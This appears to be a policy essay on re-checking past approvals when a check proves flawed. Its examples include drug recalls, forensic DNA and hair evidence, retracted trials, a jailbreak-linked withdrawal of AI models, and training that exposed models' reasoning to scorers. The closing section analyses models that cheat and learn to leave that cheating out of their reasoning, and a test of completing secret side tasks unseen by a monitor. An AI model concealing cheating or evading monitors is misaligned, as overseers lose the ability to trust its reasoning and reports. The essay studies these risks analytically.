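Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. After the US government learned of their report, it placed both models under export controls on 12 June, citing national security.

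The order restricted who could use the models rather than banning them outright. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports that it required Anthropic to immediately cut off every foreign national, including its own non-citizen staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the American use of export controls on advanced AI.

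According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had set Fable's safeguards to block many probably harmless requests so that a small failure would not expose anything dangerous. It considered the reported bypass a small failure of this kind, which had allowed only routine defensive work. To support this, it tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found that all could match the most serious result in Amazon's report. On this account, the bypass gave an attacker nothing that was not already available.

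The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". He treats a model that was already on sale as one that still needed approval, which fits the strict view well.

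Anthropic had changed the safeguard by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to recognize the reported technique. It blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. When it blocks a request, Fable's users get an answer from the older Claude Opus 4.8. Fable's underlying model had not fundamentally changed, according to Gulf News' *Claude Fable 5 is back after US ban*.

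The 99% figure covers only a technique that the people who made the repair already knew about, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, provides broader evidence, having tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that the center's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If that assessment included the old safeguards, the government suspended a model whose protection its own experts rated highly.

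Anthropic ran the eight other models only to find out whether they could do what Fable had done. In its statement, Anthropic reports no test of whether the bypass, or a variation of it, would defeat the safeguards on any of them. One of the eight was Opus 4.8, which now answers the requests that Fable's classifier blocks. Anthropic could reply that a bypass matters less on a weaker model. This argument from risk is a sensible reason to test the strongest model first. But if a failed safeguard cancels an approval, it should cancel the approval of every model that depends on a similar safeguard, at least until someone shows that the others do not share the weakness.

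The order was also broader than the reported failure because it covered Mythos. Mythos users already had access with fewer safeguards, so they would have learned little from a way around Fable's protections. Officials might still have worried about Mythos because it was the same underlying model as Fable. A published procedure would have made such choices easier to judge. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* presents the lack of a set process for approving frontier models as the biggest lesson of the episode.

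### The harm to people who depend on sound items

The main objection to suspension is that most of the people it hurts were relying on something that worked. Website owners lose visitors, patients lose a familiar medicine, and programmers lose a tool.

Certificate authorities once had 24 hours to revoke a certificate affected by any of 15 problems. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC6 version 3* (2018) extended the deadline to five days for many of these problems, because the old rule could cause "undue harm" to owners who could not replace a certificate in time. Since then the industry has mostly tried to make replacement easier. After its own incident, Let's Encrypt planned a way to warn website software of a coming revocation so that the software could fetch a new certificate automatically. Every authority must now have a plan for mass revocation and test it each year.

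Certificate lifetimes are also getting shorter, as Zhang and colleagues recommended after Heartbleed. The maximum fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and will fall to 100 in 2027 and 47 in 2029. If authorities issue 47-day certificates at a steady rate, those in use when someone discovers a flaw will have about 24 days left on average. The forum already exempts the shortest-lived certificates from compulsory revocation. An expiry date has part of the effect of a suspension, because the owner must pass the current check to continue, but everyone knows the date in advance and can prepare.

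A medicine takes much longer to replace. The Swiss Times' *Drug shortages* (2024) expected the Synapse suspensions to make an existing shortage of generics worse. The European Medicines Agency addressed this with the exception for critical medicines, which national regulators apply according to the illness and the alternatives available in their country. The evidence for a critical medicine is no better than for the others, but the regulator lets it stay on the market because its absence would do more harm. This amounts to putting a larger C into the formula. The deadline for a new study keeps the exception from becoming permanent. In the GVK case, the agency advised patients to keep taking their medicines as prescribed while national authorities decided what to suspend.

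Fable and Mythos were withdrawn without warning, with no exception for critical users. Mythos was helping users find and fix security holes, so its absence may have made some systems less safe. The government partly addressed this on 26 June, when it allowed a set of American organizations to use Mythos again, four days before it lifted the controls altogether. Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of a bypass. It would account for how much a bypass adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use. Companies and governments could then save the most drastic responses for the worst cases.

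Fable's users could also switch to other models, and they'd had only three days to build anything around it. Withdrawing a model after a year would disrupt far more work.

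## The case for re-checking the riskiest approvals first

Supporters of re-checking the riskiest approvals first think that leaving all old approvals in place, or suspending all of them, ignores information that is easy to get. A developer usually knows how many people use a model, which tools it can operate and when it was approved. The developer can use these facts to find the few approvals where a defect is likely or would do serious harm, re-check those, and leave the rest in place.

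Even a rough sort by risk can save a lot of work. In the earlier example, 20 of 970 approved items were defective, and re-checking them all found one defect for about every 51 items. Suppose the sort puts half of the defective items into a group of 100. Re-checking that group finds one defect for about every 11 items, compared with one for about every 92 among the other 870, so the first 100 re-checks find as many defects as the remaining 870.

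### When a re-check is worth its cost

Let q be the chance that an item is defective, and d the chance that a re-review finds the defect if there is one. A is the harm avoided by finding it, and K is the cost of the re-check. A re-review can also go wrong, so let f be the chance that it flags a sound item and W the cost of withdrawing that item by mistake. A re-check is worthwhile when

q × d × A > K + (1 − q) × f × W

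A re-check is worth doing only if the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds the cost of the re-check plus the expected cost of wrongly withdrawing a sound item.

Two hypothetical models passed the same flawed check, and each has a 2% chance of being defective. A re-check costs $200,000, finds half of all defects and wrongly flags 2% of sound models.

| | Widely used model | Little-used model |
|---|---|---|
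| Harm avoided if the re-check finds a defect (A) | $100 million | $1 million |
| Cost of wrongly withdrawing the model (W) | $5 million | $50,000 |
| Expected benefit of the re-check | $1 million | $10,000 |
| Expected cost of the re-check | $298,000 | $201,000 |
| Chance of a defect (q) above which the re-check pays | 0.6% | 40% |

The two models are equally likely to be defective, but only the first is worth re-checking. If the developer had saved the old test outputs and could regrade them for $5,000, the second would be worth re-checking too.

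Nobody can reliably estimate the dollar cost of the harm a defective model might do, but the rule often works with rough estimates. For the widely used model, the estimate could be three times too high without changing the answer.

Doctors use a similar rule to decide whether to test a patient. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes two thresholds that Pauker and Kassirer introduced. Below the lower one, disease is too unlikely to justify a test. Between the two, the doctor should test, and above the higher one, the doctor should treat without waiting for a test. For approvals, this means leaving most alone, re-checking some, and suspending the few that are too dangerous to leave in use during a re-review.

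### What a random sample can find

An owner who doesn't know how common defects are can re-check a random sample before deciding what to do about the rest. The defect rates among approved items in the first section were 0.2%, 2.1% and 9.1%. If a re-check catches 95% of defects, a sample of 300 would usually turn up none or one at the lowest rate, about six at the middle rate and about 26 at the highest.

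If a re-check of n sampled approvals finds no defects, the 95% upper bound on the defect rate is about 3/n, or about 1% for 300 approvals. This assumes the re-check catches every defect. If it catches only half, the bound doubles to about 2%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, similarly warns readers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for harm.

The bound also holds only if the sampled items are independent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that test questions often come in families of close variants. With 25 questions to a family and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, a test provides only about 29% as much information as the same number of independent questions. Three hundred clean results would then count as fewer than 90 independent ones, and the bound would rise to about 3.4%.

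The same arithmetic applies to cases within a single item, such as a model's answers or training episodes. The table gives the chance that a random sample includes at least one affected case.

| Share of cases affected | 100 samples | 300 samples | 3,000 samples | 30,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
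| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 95% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

While Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview, about 8% of training episodes mistakenly exposed the model's reasoning text (the steps it writes before answering) to the scoring system. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that an audit of 100 random samples would probably have caught this error if the auditor knew to look for it. An earlier error of the same kind affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so the same audit would have had at most a 1% chance of including an affected sample.

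A rare fault can matter in a heavily used model. Kaur calculates how much testing the consequences of a mistake can justify. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and that before testing, the model is equally likely to have a given harm rate or half that rate. The evidence for the lower rate is strong enough to justify release only after 915 harmless results in a row if the higher rate is 1%, or 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

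### Searching for rare faults

Random sampling finds rare faults inefficiently because nearly every sample contains no fault. A targeted search looks where faults are more likely or would matter more. The rarer of Anthropic's two errors was concentrated near the end of training, and Redwood Research suggests focusing some audits on the parts of training that influence the model unusually strongly. It also suggests altering only the reasoning text in many episodes and checking whether the score changes, which would show that the scoring system has access to that text. A computer can run this test on far more episodes than people could read.

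Failures also tend to cluster. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave three small models many variants of the same school mathematics problems. In one problem, 82% of one model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. Their method starts with random variants, shifts toward the kinds that fail, and corrects the final estimate for the uneven sampling. In the best case, uniform sampling needed 156 times as many runs to reach the same precision. However, the method must find some failures before it can target similar variants, and the researchers excluded combinations of model and problem with too few failures to study.

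*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a similar kind of weighted sampling to estimate how often models give harmful answers, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolated instead. It measured how likely each test question was to produce a harmful answer, then used the riskiest questions to predict what a larger set would contain. When it used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of its forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The forecasts assume that future questions resemble the tested ones.

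All of these methods require someone to define the failure in advance. They can greatly reduce the work of a re-review when the repair has revealed what the old check missed, but they help little with a fault that nobody has thought of.

### Recall classes and priority lists

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts recalls by how dangerous the product is. The legal definitions in the table come from the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, and the examples and counts come from GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025).

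| Class | Danger from using the product | Example | Device recalls, fiscal years 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | Blood pump catheters that pierced the heart wall | 350 |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm | Replacement joints in faulty packaging that could make them wear out early | 3,468 |
| III | Harm unlikely | Breathing equipment labeled with the wrong expiration date | 116 |

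According to FindLaw's *Health hazard evaluation and recall classification*, the FDA considers the seriousness of a hazard, its likelihood and its consequences before assigning a recall class. These factors are close to the quantities on the left side of the decision rule.

A recall can leave the product in place while the company repairs, relabels or inspects it, and an insulin pump may need only new software. The recall plan specifies whether to contact wholesalers, shops or individual users, and whether to warn the public. The company may have to confirm that all recipients have acted, or only 10% or 2% of them, or it may not have to check at all. The regulation, as published on FindLaw, also requires the plan to account for whether essential products will remain available. An AI developer has a similar range of remedies, such as warning users, adding a filter, restricting access or withdrawing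 the model.

Recall classes apply once somebody has found a fault. Regulators also need a way to choose which approved items to examine, and EPA has had one for existing chemicals since Congress changed the law in 2016. EPA designates a chemical high-priority if it may pose an unreasonable risk, and low-priority if an evaluation is not currently warranted. The criteria include hazard, exposure, how long the chemical persists, how much companies produce, and whether they store it near important sources of drinking water. EPA can collect most of this information before it starts a full evaluation.

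EPA's *Prioritization Actions Under TSCA* lists 25 high-priority and 20 low-priority designations by the end of 2024, about one designation for every 930 chemicals in active use. EPA has missed most of its deadlines, which has often delayed work on even the high-priority chemicals.

FDA has also struggled with lower-priority work. GAO found that it often skipped in-person checks and reviews of companies' progress reports because it had moved staff to class I recalls and to the early stages of other recalls. When reviewers have too little time, they may never reach the items lower on the list, and the middle view then becomes much the same as leaving those approvals alone. A deadline for the whole list would help only if there were enough reviewers to meet it.

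### Ranking without a reliable check

Critics can object that the flawed check was supposed to identify the risky items, so its failure leaves no reliable way to rank them. This is a serious problem if the ranking uses the old results, because the most dangerous item could easily have one of the best scores and be re-checked last.

But much of the ranking can rest on information that doesn't depend on the old result, such as the number of users, the tools a model can operate and the cost of a re-check. Records of which version of the check passed an item can narrow the search further. A developer can also re-check a random sample of the lowest-ranked items. If many are defective, the ranking is poor and the developer should widen the re-review.

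Missing information can be a reason to re-check an approval sooner. Under the 2016 law, EPA must designate a chemical high-priority if, after any extension to gather information, the agency still doesn't know enough to designate the chemical low-priority. The same default for AI would prevent a developer from getting a low-priority ranking just by keeping poor records.

The objection is strongest where a single use could do enormous harm. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, one malicious user might be enough, so the number of users is a poor guide to its risk. The ranking has to consider the worst the model could plausibly do, and a flawed test of dangerous abilities leaves that uncertain. Developers should probably re-check such models even if few people use them.

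### Who does the ranking

A company that ranks its own approvals has a reason to put the suspect ones low on the list. FDA relies heavily on companies to report problems with their own products. GAO found that manufacturers had identified the problem in 96% of the 3,934 device recalls it studied. FDA identified 145 problems and ordered no recalls. It last ordered one in 1992.

The 96% figure could mean that most manufacturers are honest, or that FDA rarely discovers what they hide. GAO describes one company that had not reported cases in which its warming blanket burned patients. An FDA inspector discovered this in 2023, and the company started a recall in December 2024. When a manufacturer starts a recall, FDA can recommend changes to the plan but cannot impose them. Still, FDA decides the recall's class, and it can inspect factories without waiting for a report.

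Handing the work to a public agency still leaves some incentive to find no problems, because an agency with a backlog benefits from finishing quickly. Borst (2026), in *Watchdog warns of safety shortcut in EPA chemical reviews*, describes a training video in which an EPA adviser told staff to study a chemical "until the answer is affirmative" and "when it passes, stop". This could be reasonable if the first estimate deliberately overstates the risk, since a chemical that passes even then needs no further work. But if staff can keep changing the assumptions until a chemical passes, they are repeating the mistake of retesting an item until it passes by luck.

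Kaur recommends that developers publish their sampling plan and decision criteria before testing a model, and that independent evaluators assess whether the test can support the claim. For a re-review, the owner could also publish the ranking criteria in advance and let an outsider choose the random sample. The owner would still supply much of the information but would find it harder to steer the re-review away from a suspected defect.

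The choice among the three views depends partly on how often a re-review changes the verdict. The more often it does, the more reason there is to suspend old approvals rather than let them stand. It also matters whether the flaw spreads to later items and whether anyone can remove it from an approved item. If no one can, the owner can only contain the flaw or withdraw the item. Re-checking the riskiest items first works only if people can find the items that the flaw affected.

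## How often re-review changes the verdict in medicine, forensic science and research

Regulators, prosecutors and researchers have sometimes reopened thousands of old approvals, which provides some evidence of how often re-review changes the verdict. The headline figures range from about 1% to 96%, mostly because the reviews counted different things.

### Drugs approved for safety alone

From 1938, a company that wanted to sell a new drug in the United States had to give FDA evidence that the drug was safe, but usually not that it worked. An application took effect automatically after 60 days unless FDA intervened. In 1962 Congress required substantial evidence of effectiveness, and it applied the new standard to drugs approved under the 1938 law too, about 4,000 of which were still on the market.

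FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* reports that the agency hired the National Academy of Sciences in 1966 to make the re-review's first assessment, known as the Drug Efficacy Study. Thirty panels of six experts spent three years reviewing the evidence manufacturers submitted for about 3,400 products with a total of 16,000 approved uses. The panels found only 12% of the drugs effective for everything their makers claimed, and rated 40% of the uses as less than effective.

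The FDA then had to turn these ratings into decisions. It analyzed more data, designed new trials where necessary, and often had to fight companies in hearings and in court. By 1984 it had finished 98% of the work and found about a third of the drugs ineffective.

The share of changed verdicts was therefore 88% counting drugs with at least one unsupported claim, 40% counting individual uses, and about a third counting drugs that failed altogether. A drug that worked for one of its uses could stay on sale for that use. After a re-review, a developer could likewise withdraw an AI model from unsupervised work but keep it for answering questions.

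The last 2% of the work has taken longer than the rest. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a final decision on certain hormone tablets from 27 May 2026, in a case whose original docket number dates from 1976. Five proceedings are still open, including one on amphetamines. FDA lets a drug stay on the market while its proceeding is open, so a company with a doubtful product gains from delay, as supporters of suspension would predict.

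The failure rate was high because, under the old check, FDA had rarely asked for proof that a drug worked. The exceptions included drugs that were claimed to treat a deadly disease that already had an effective treatment. Otherwise, an ineffective drug was about as likely to pass as an effective one. In the formula from the first section, s was close to zero, so ineffective drugs were about as common among approved drugs as among submitted ones.

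### DNA samples in Queensland

Until early 2018, the state forensic laboratory in Queensland, Australia, automatically concentrated samples that contained very little DNA and tried to get a DNA profile from them. It then stopped doing this automatically and reported many such samples as having insufficient DNA for further processing. *Forensics* (2022), which quotes the interim report of a public inquiry, gives the affected range as 0.001 to 0.0088 nanograms per microliter.

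In these cases, the police and courts accepted a negative result from a sample that could have yielded a useful profile. This kind of mistake can let an offender escape or deprive an innocent person of evidence that somebody else was there.

Walter Sofronoff, a former judge, led the inquiry in 2022. He found "grave maladministration involving dishonesty" and managers who had put speed ahead of accuracy, according to The New Daily's *Crimes review as report exposes labratory lies* (2022). Another retired judge, Annabelle Bennett, led a second inquiry in 2023. It examined an automated DNA extraction method that the laboratory had used from 2007 to 2016 without validating it, as AAP's *Second report into troubled DNA lab to be handed down* describes. The method recovered up to 92% less DNA than the manual technique.

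The Queensland Government (2024) counted 40,701 cases that might need review. It included every major crime case the laboratory had processed in the periods the two inquiries covered, so the figure includes cases the flaws may not have affected. Lawyers read the files of cases that have been to court, and police read those of cases that are unsolved or withdrawn. The laboratory re-examines only the cases they pass on.

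In the year to June 2024, a team of three at the state prosecutor's office reviewed 358 closed cases and recommended four (1.1%) for retesting, according to the Queensland Office of the Director of Public Prosecutions' *Annual Report 2023* (2024). At that pace the team would have needed more than a century to review the whole list, though the police were to take some of it. The work has since sped up, and the historical backlog has fallen from about 40,000 to 20,000, according to a news report republished in May 2026 by the Charles Smith Blog (2026).

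The lawyers were looking for closed cases in which further testing seemed worthwhile, so the 1.1% doesn't measure the share of faulty tests or wrong verdicts. DNA evidence is often irrelevant to the dispute. Of the 791 current cases the same office logged that year because they involved DNA evidence, it dropped 223 after finding that the DNA had no bearing on anything in dispute.

Government Career's *DNA lab re-testing slowly*, an undated news item, reports a much higher figure, with new evidence found in 23% of 445 cases that the state had revisited. Both figures could be right, because the flawed tests may often have missed evidence but less often changed the outcome of a case.

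Some outcomes have changed or may yet change. An email released by Queensland Health describes a 2023 review in the case of Kardell Lomas, a pregnant woman murdered in 2019. Scientists reinterpreted the existing DNA profiles under new guidelines, and the defendant pleaded guilty. Clark reports in *Double jeopardy* that in June 2026 prosecutors asked a court to overturn a man's rape acquittal because retesting had produced new DNA evidence.

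That application was possible only because Queensland changed its law in 2024. Until then, prosecutors could seek a retrial after an acquittal only for murder. Barton reports in *Wave of case issues expected in mass DNA retesting* that Parliament also had to change the storage rules, because the laboratory would otherwise have destroyed samples before anyone could retest them. How often a re-review changes a verdict therefore depends partly on whether the law allows a change and whether the evidence still exists.

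The repaired laboratory has also had serious problems. The Queensland Government (2025) published findings that the laboratory had systemic contamination and had given police and courts unreliable results since early 2023. The median wait for DNA results in major crimes was 412 days, although police required them within 14. The statement is partisan, since it blames the previous government, but the laboratory's director did resign after the contamination came to light.

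In August 2026 the laboratory was auditing almost 1,000 of its recent statements to courts. Wuth reports in *Scandal-hit DNA laboratory audits hundreds of cases* that 10% to 15% of the first 300 contained mistakes such as a wrong date or case number. The laboratory maintains that the DNA analysis itself was sound.

Kirsty Wright, the forensic scientist whose complaints led to the inquiries, had wanted the state to close the laboratory temporarily. She argued that a broken laboratory could not fix itself while also handling new cases and 41,000 old ones. The state replied that closing it would not speed up the testing.

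Taxpayers are bearing the cost. The state has provided A$50 million to clear the testing backlog, A$6 million for prosecutors, and A$10 million over four years to support victims. It added more than A$37 million over four years for the laboratory (Queensland Government, 2026). Much of this money pays for current cases, so the total can't be used to calculate the cost per reopened case.

### Hair comparison at the FBI

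For decades, FBI examiners compared hairs from crime scenes with suspects' hairs under a microscope and testified about the results. Wisconsin Watch's *Hair analysis* (2017) explains how this testimony went beyond the science. Some examiners stated or implied that a hair could have come from only one person, although hairs are not distinctive enough to show that without DNA testing. Others assigned a statistical weight to the match.

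The FBI and the US Justice Department reviewed the old cases together with the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted prisoners, and an association of defense lawyers. They identified nearly 3,000 cases and had reviewed about 500 by March 2015. The Innocence Project's *FBI Agents Gave Erroneous Testimony* gives the early results. Prosecutors had used an examiner's testimony against the defendant in 268 trials, and the testimony contained erroneous statements in 257 of them, or 96%. Testimony contained such statements in 33 of at least 35 cases that ended in a death sentence. Nearly all the examiners, 26 of 28, had made such errors in testimony or in written reports.

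The 96% measures how often the check was flawed, not how often juries convicted innocent people. The reviewers read transcripts and laboratory reports, which can show that an examiner exaggerated but not whose hair it was. According to WhoWhatWhy's *FBI*, many of the convictions also rested on other evidence. To find out how many convictions were wrong, somebody would have to examine the rest of the evidence in each case or test any surviving hairs for DNA.

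Even so, the testimony may have persuaded some juries to convict defendants they would otherwise have acquitted, and the errors gave some defendants grounds for appeal. The review came too late for 14 others who, according to WhoWhatWhy, had been executed or had died in prison.

Auditors could likewise find an overstated conclusion in nearly every AI system card without showing how many of the models were dangerous.

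### Meta-analyses that relied on retracted trials

Medical researchers often combine the results of several trials in a meta-analysis, and doctors' guidelines draw on these analyses. Journals later retract some of the trials, most often because of problems with the data. A retraction corrects the record for that trial but does not change the published meta-analyses that included it.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, measured how removing retracted trials changes the results of meta-analyses. They began with 1,330 retracted trials and found 847 reviews that had included at least one of them in a meta-analysis. They tried to reproduce each published result from its original data and succeeded for 3,902 of 4,095 meta-analyses. Then they removed the retracted trials and recalculated the results.

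| What changed without the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Direction of the effect, for example from benefit to harm | 8.4% |
| Whether the result was statistically significant | 16.0% |
| Either direction or significance | 20.6% |
| Both direction and significance | 3.9% |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% |

Nearly four in five of these meta-analyses kept both their direction and their significance, even though each had relied on at least one retracted trial. Typically only one trial was retracted, and it made up about a sixth of the total. Results based on few trials changed more often. Direction also changed more often for harms (11.6%) than for benefits (8.0%), which the researchers attribute partly to harms being rarer and reported in fewer trials.

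Some of the changes probably have little to do with false data. Results changed about as often when the journal had retracted the trial for a reason other than false data, such as a problem with authorship or ethics approval. Removing any trial leaves less evidence, which can by itself turn a barely significant result into a non-significant one.

A changed result does not always lead to worse treatment either. One review combined 19 trials of two anti-nausea drugs, and patients who took droperidol seemed 36% more likely to feel sick than those who took granisetron. Without the retracted trials, only three were left, and they showed no clear difference. A guideline cited the review but did not use that result. *Nuancing the Interpretation of the Impact of Retracted Trials*, a response to the study, argues more generally that guideline panels weigh other evidence, so citing an affected review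 doesn't necessarily distort their advice.

Xu and colleagues linked the 68 most seriously affected reviews to 157 guideline documents. Most reviews that had included retracted trials had never issued a correction. More than a third of the 847 reviews came out after a journal had already retracted one of their trials, so in those cases the retraction failed to protect even later decisions.

The re-review was quick and needed no new patients. The team registered its plan in April 2023, and the journal accepted the paper in March 2025. Sixty trained student volunteers copied out the data and three specialists did the recalculations, which was possible because most reviews had published the numbers behind each result.

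### Why the rates differ

| Review | What was wrong | Approvals in question | Result | Time | Who paid or did the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Efficacy Study | The old check rarely covered effectiveness | About 3,400 drugs | About a third ineffective | 18 years for 98% of the work; five cases still open | FDA hired the panels; manufacturers supplied evidence |
| Queensland DNA | The laboratory did not fully test weak samples, and one method lost DNA | 40,701 cases | Prosecutors sent 4 of the first 358 closed cases for retesting | About half the backlog left in May 2026 | The state |
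| FBI hair comparison | Examiners overstated their findings | Nearly 3,000 cases | Errors in 257 of 268 trials; number of wrongful convictions unknown | Still under way in 2017 | The FBI, the Justice Department and two outside groups |
| Retracted trials | Published results relied on trials that journals later withdrew | 3,902 meta-analyses | 20.6% changed direction or significance | About two years | Researchers and student volunteers |

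The new standard for drugs overturned many approvals because it required a check that nobody had done for most of them. The Queensland threshold, by contrast, affected only samples within a narrow range, and those samples mattered only in cases that depended on them. A retracted trial mattered most where there was little other evidence. The European Medicines Agency's suspensions give no comparable rate because they were based on missing evidence.

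These differences are large enough to affect whether to suspend approvals or let them stand. If a third of approved items are defective, suspending them all does less expected harm than letting them stand when a defective item does more than twice as much harm as the absence of a sound one. If 1.1% are defective, a defective item has to do more than 90 times as much harm. The FDA nevertheless left the old drugs on sale during its review.

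### Why these rates are probably too high

People rarely reopen thousands of approvals without a reason. The FBI review began after the Washington Post reported three wrongful convictions that had relied heavily on hair comparison, according to Contexts' *Microscopic Hair Comparison and the Sociology of Science*. In Queensland, concerns about testing first arose after the 2013 killing of Shandee Blackburn. Xu and colleagues looked only at meta-analyses that they knew contained a retracted trial. The rate among all published meta-analyses would be much lower, because most presumably contain none.

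The earlier example of 970 approved items, 20 of them defective, shows how large this effect can be. If reviewers suspect half of the defective items and 5% of the sound ones, they will review about 58 items and find that 10, or 17%, are defective. Applying that rate to all 970 items would give an estimate of about 167 defects instead of 20. Among the items nobody suspected, the true rate is only 1.1%.

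Selection can also affect which checks are re-reviewed, rather than which items. The Drug Efficacy Study covered all the drugs still on sale that FDA had approved for safety alone, so its result is a fair estimate for that class, but it would be a poor guide to drugs that had passed a working test of effectiveness. Likewise, the Queensland review covers every major crime case from the affected years, but a laboratory without a scandal would probably have fewer errors to find.

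The early Queensland figure is also uncertain because the sample is small. Four cases out of 358 are compatible with a true rate of about 0.3% to 2.9%. If the first files were typical of the rest, that would mean roughly 120 to 1,200 recommendations for retesting across all 40,701 cases.

Some errors go the other way. The Drug Efficacy Study did not include drugs that had already failed and left the market. Xu and colleagues could remove only the trials that journals had retracted, so any undetected fraud stayed in their recalculated results. A lawyer deciding from the file whether a sample deserves retesting can also guess wrong. So none of these reviews gives an exact defect rate, but selection is probably the larger problem for anyone applying their figures elsewhere.

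### What carries over to AI

The reasons these percentages differ are more useful than the percentages, which don't apply to language models. For example, the share of 1950s drugs that did not work is no guide to how many language models have a hidden dangerous ability.

When a developer adds a test for a defect it has never tested for before, its older models are like the drugs approved before 1962. No one has screened them for that defect, so it may be as common among them as among models that have never been tested at all. If the developer only moves a pass mark, the verdict changes only for models that scored between the old mark and the new one, and the developer can identify those from saved scores. If some of the questions in a benchmark were faulty, the effect of removing them depends on how many good ones remain, much as it does for trials in a meta-analysis.

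Many convictions and meta-analyses still had other evidence to support them when one piece failed. Developers also run many tests before releasing a model, but these tests offer less protection if the same language model grades most of them.

An AI re-review should usually be faster and cheaper than these were, because a developer that has kept a model's weights can test an exact copy as often as it likes, while a laboratory can use up or discard a DNA sample. Speed also matters more for AI. The drug panels took three years just to produce their first ratings, which is nearly as long as OpenAI offered the original GPT-3 models.

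A tablet contains the same ingredients in a trial as in a pharmacy, but an AI model can sometimes detect that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result. Running the same test again may therefore produce the same wrong answer.

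## What re-review found in released AI models

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered that they had accidentally shown their models' reasoning text to the systems that score the models during training. Both companies had already released some of the affected models. The error matters because developers and outside researchers read this text for signs that a model is cheating or planning something harmful.

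In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scoring system rates the attempt, and training makes highly rated behavior more common. If the scoring system has access to the model's reasoning text, it may give a lower score to an attempt whose reasoning reveals cheating. Training could then reduce the cheating, or only reduce how often the reasoning reveals it.

Suppose a model cheats on 100 of 10,000 tasks and admits it in its reasoning text 80 times. If training halves the admissions without reducing the cheating, a reviewer who relies on the reasoning text will find 40 cases and may conclude that the model has become more honest. Repeating the check won't correct this. Fixing the scoring code protects later models, but a model that has already learned to leave its cheating out of its reasoning text will probably keep doing so. To re-review it, the developer needs other evidence,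 such as a record of the model's actions.

### Anthropic's errors

In December, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card to clarify that it was still not training on the model's reasoning text. Two months later, in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic disclosed the smaller of its two errors, which affected fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. In every affected episode, a simulated user had asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse.

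On 10 February 2026, Anthropic published a separate report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developers' work. In it, Anthropic said it did not train models in ways that would directly encourage their reasoning to look any particular way. This claim supported its argument that Opus 4.6 was probably not doing sophisticated reasoning that researchers couldn't see.

The assurance turned out to be too strong. In its April report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed the larger error, which affected about 8% of episodes across three kinds of task: operating software through a graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The error had also affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The April report repeats February's assurance almost word for word, but Anthropic now says it does not "generally" train models in such ways.

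Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. It thought the error could plausibly have made the model better at keeping secrets or at reasoning without showing it. Two kinds of test bear on this:

- Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning text with a paraphrase and found that it solved mathematics problems just as well. This suggests that the model was not hiding useful information in its choice of words, at least in mathematics. It doesn't show that the model writes down everything relevant.
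- In another test, a model has to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Among attempts with long reasoning texts, the success rate was about 3.8%, up from roughly zero for earlier models. A second test of this kind showed no clear change from Opus 4.6.

From these and other tests, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview might be better than Opus 4.6 at controlling what its reasoning text reveals, but that this ability was still low. Anthropic was moderately confident that its monitoring would work in most situations, and it rated the overall risk very low, though higher than for earlier models.

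The tests cannot isolate the effect of the error, because Opus 4.6 had it too. A comparison with Opus 4.5 might be more informative, since Anthropic has reported no such error in that model. In the February system card, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 mentioned the secret side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, compared with 26% for Opus 4.6. The error could have contributed to this drop, but so could many other things. Anthropic changed the instructions for the test, and it suggested at the time that training on earlier models' reasoning might be partly responsible. Retraining Opus 4.6 without the error would help separate these causes, but Anthropic doesn't mention such an experiment where it discusses the error.

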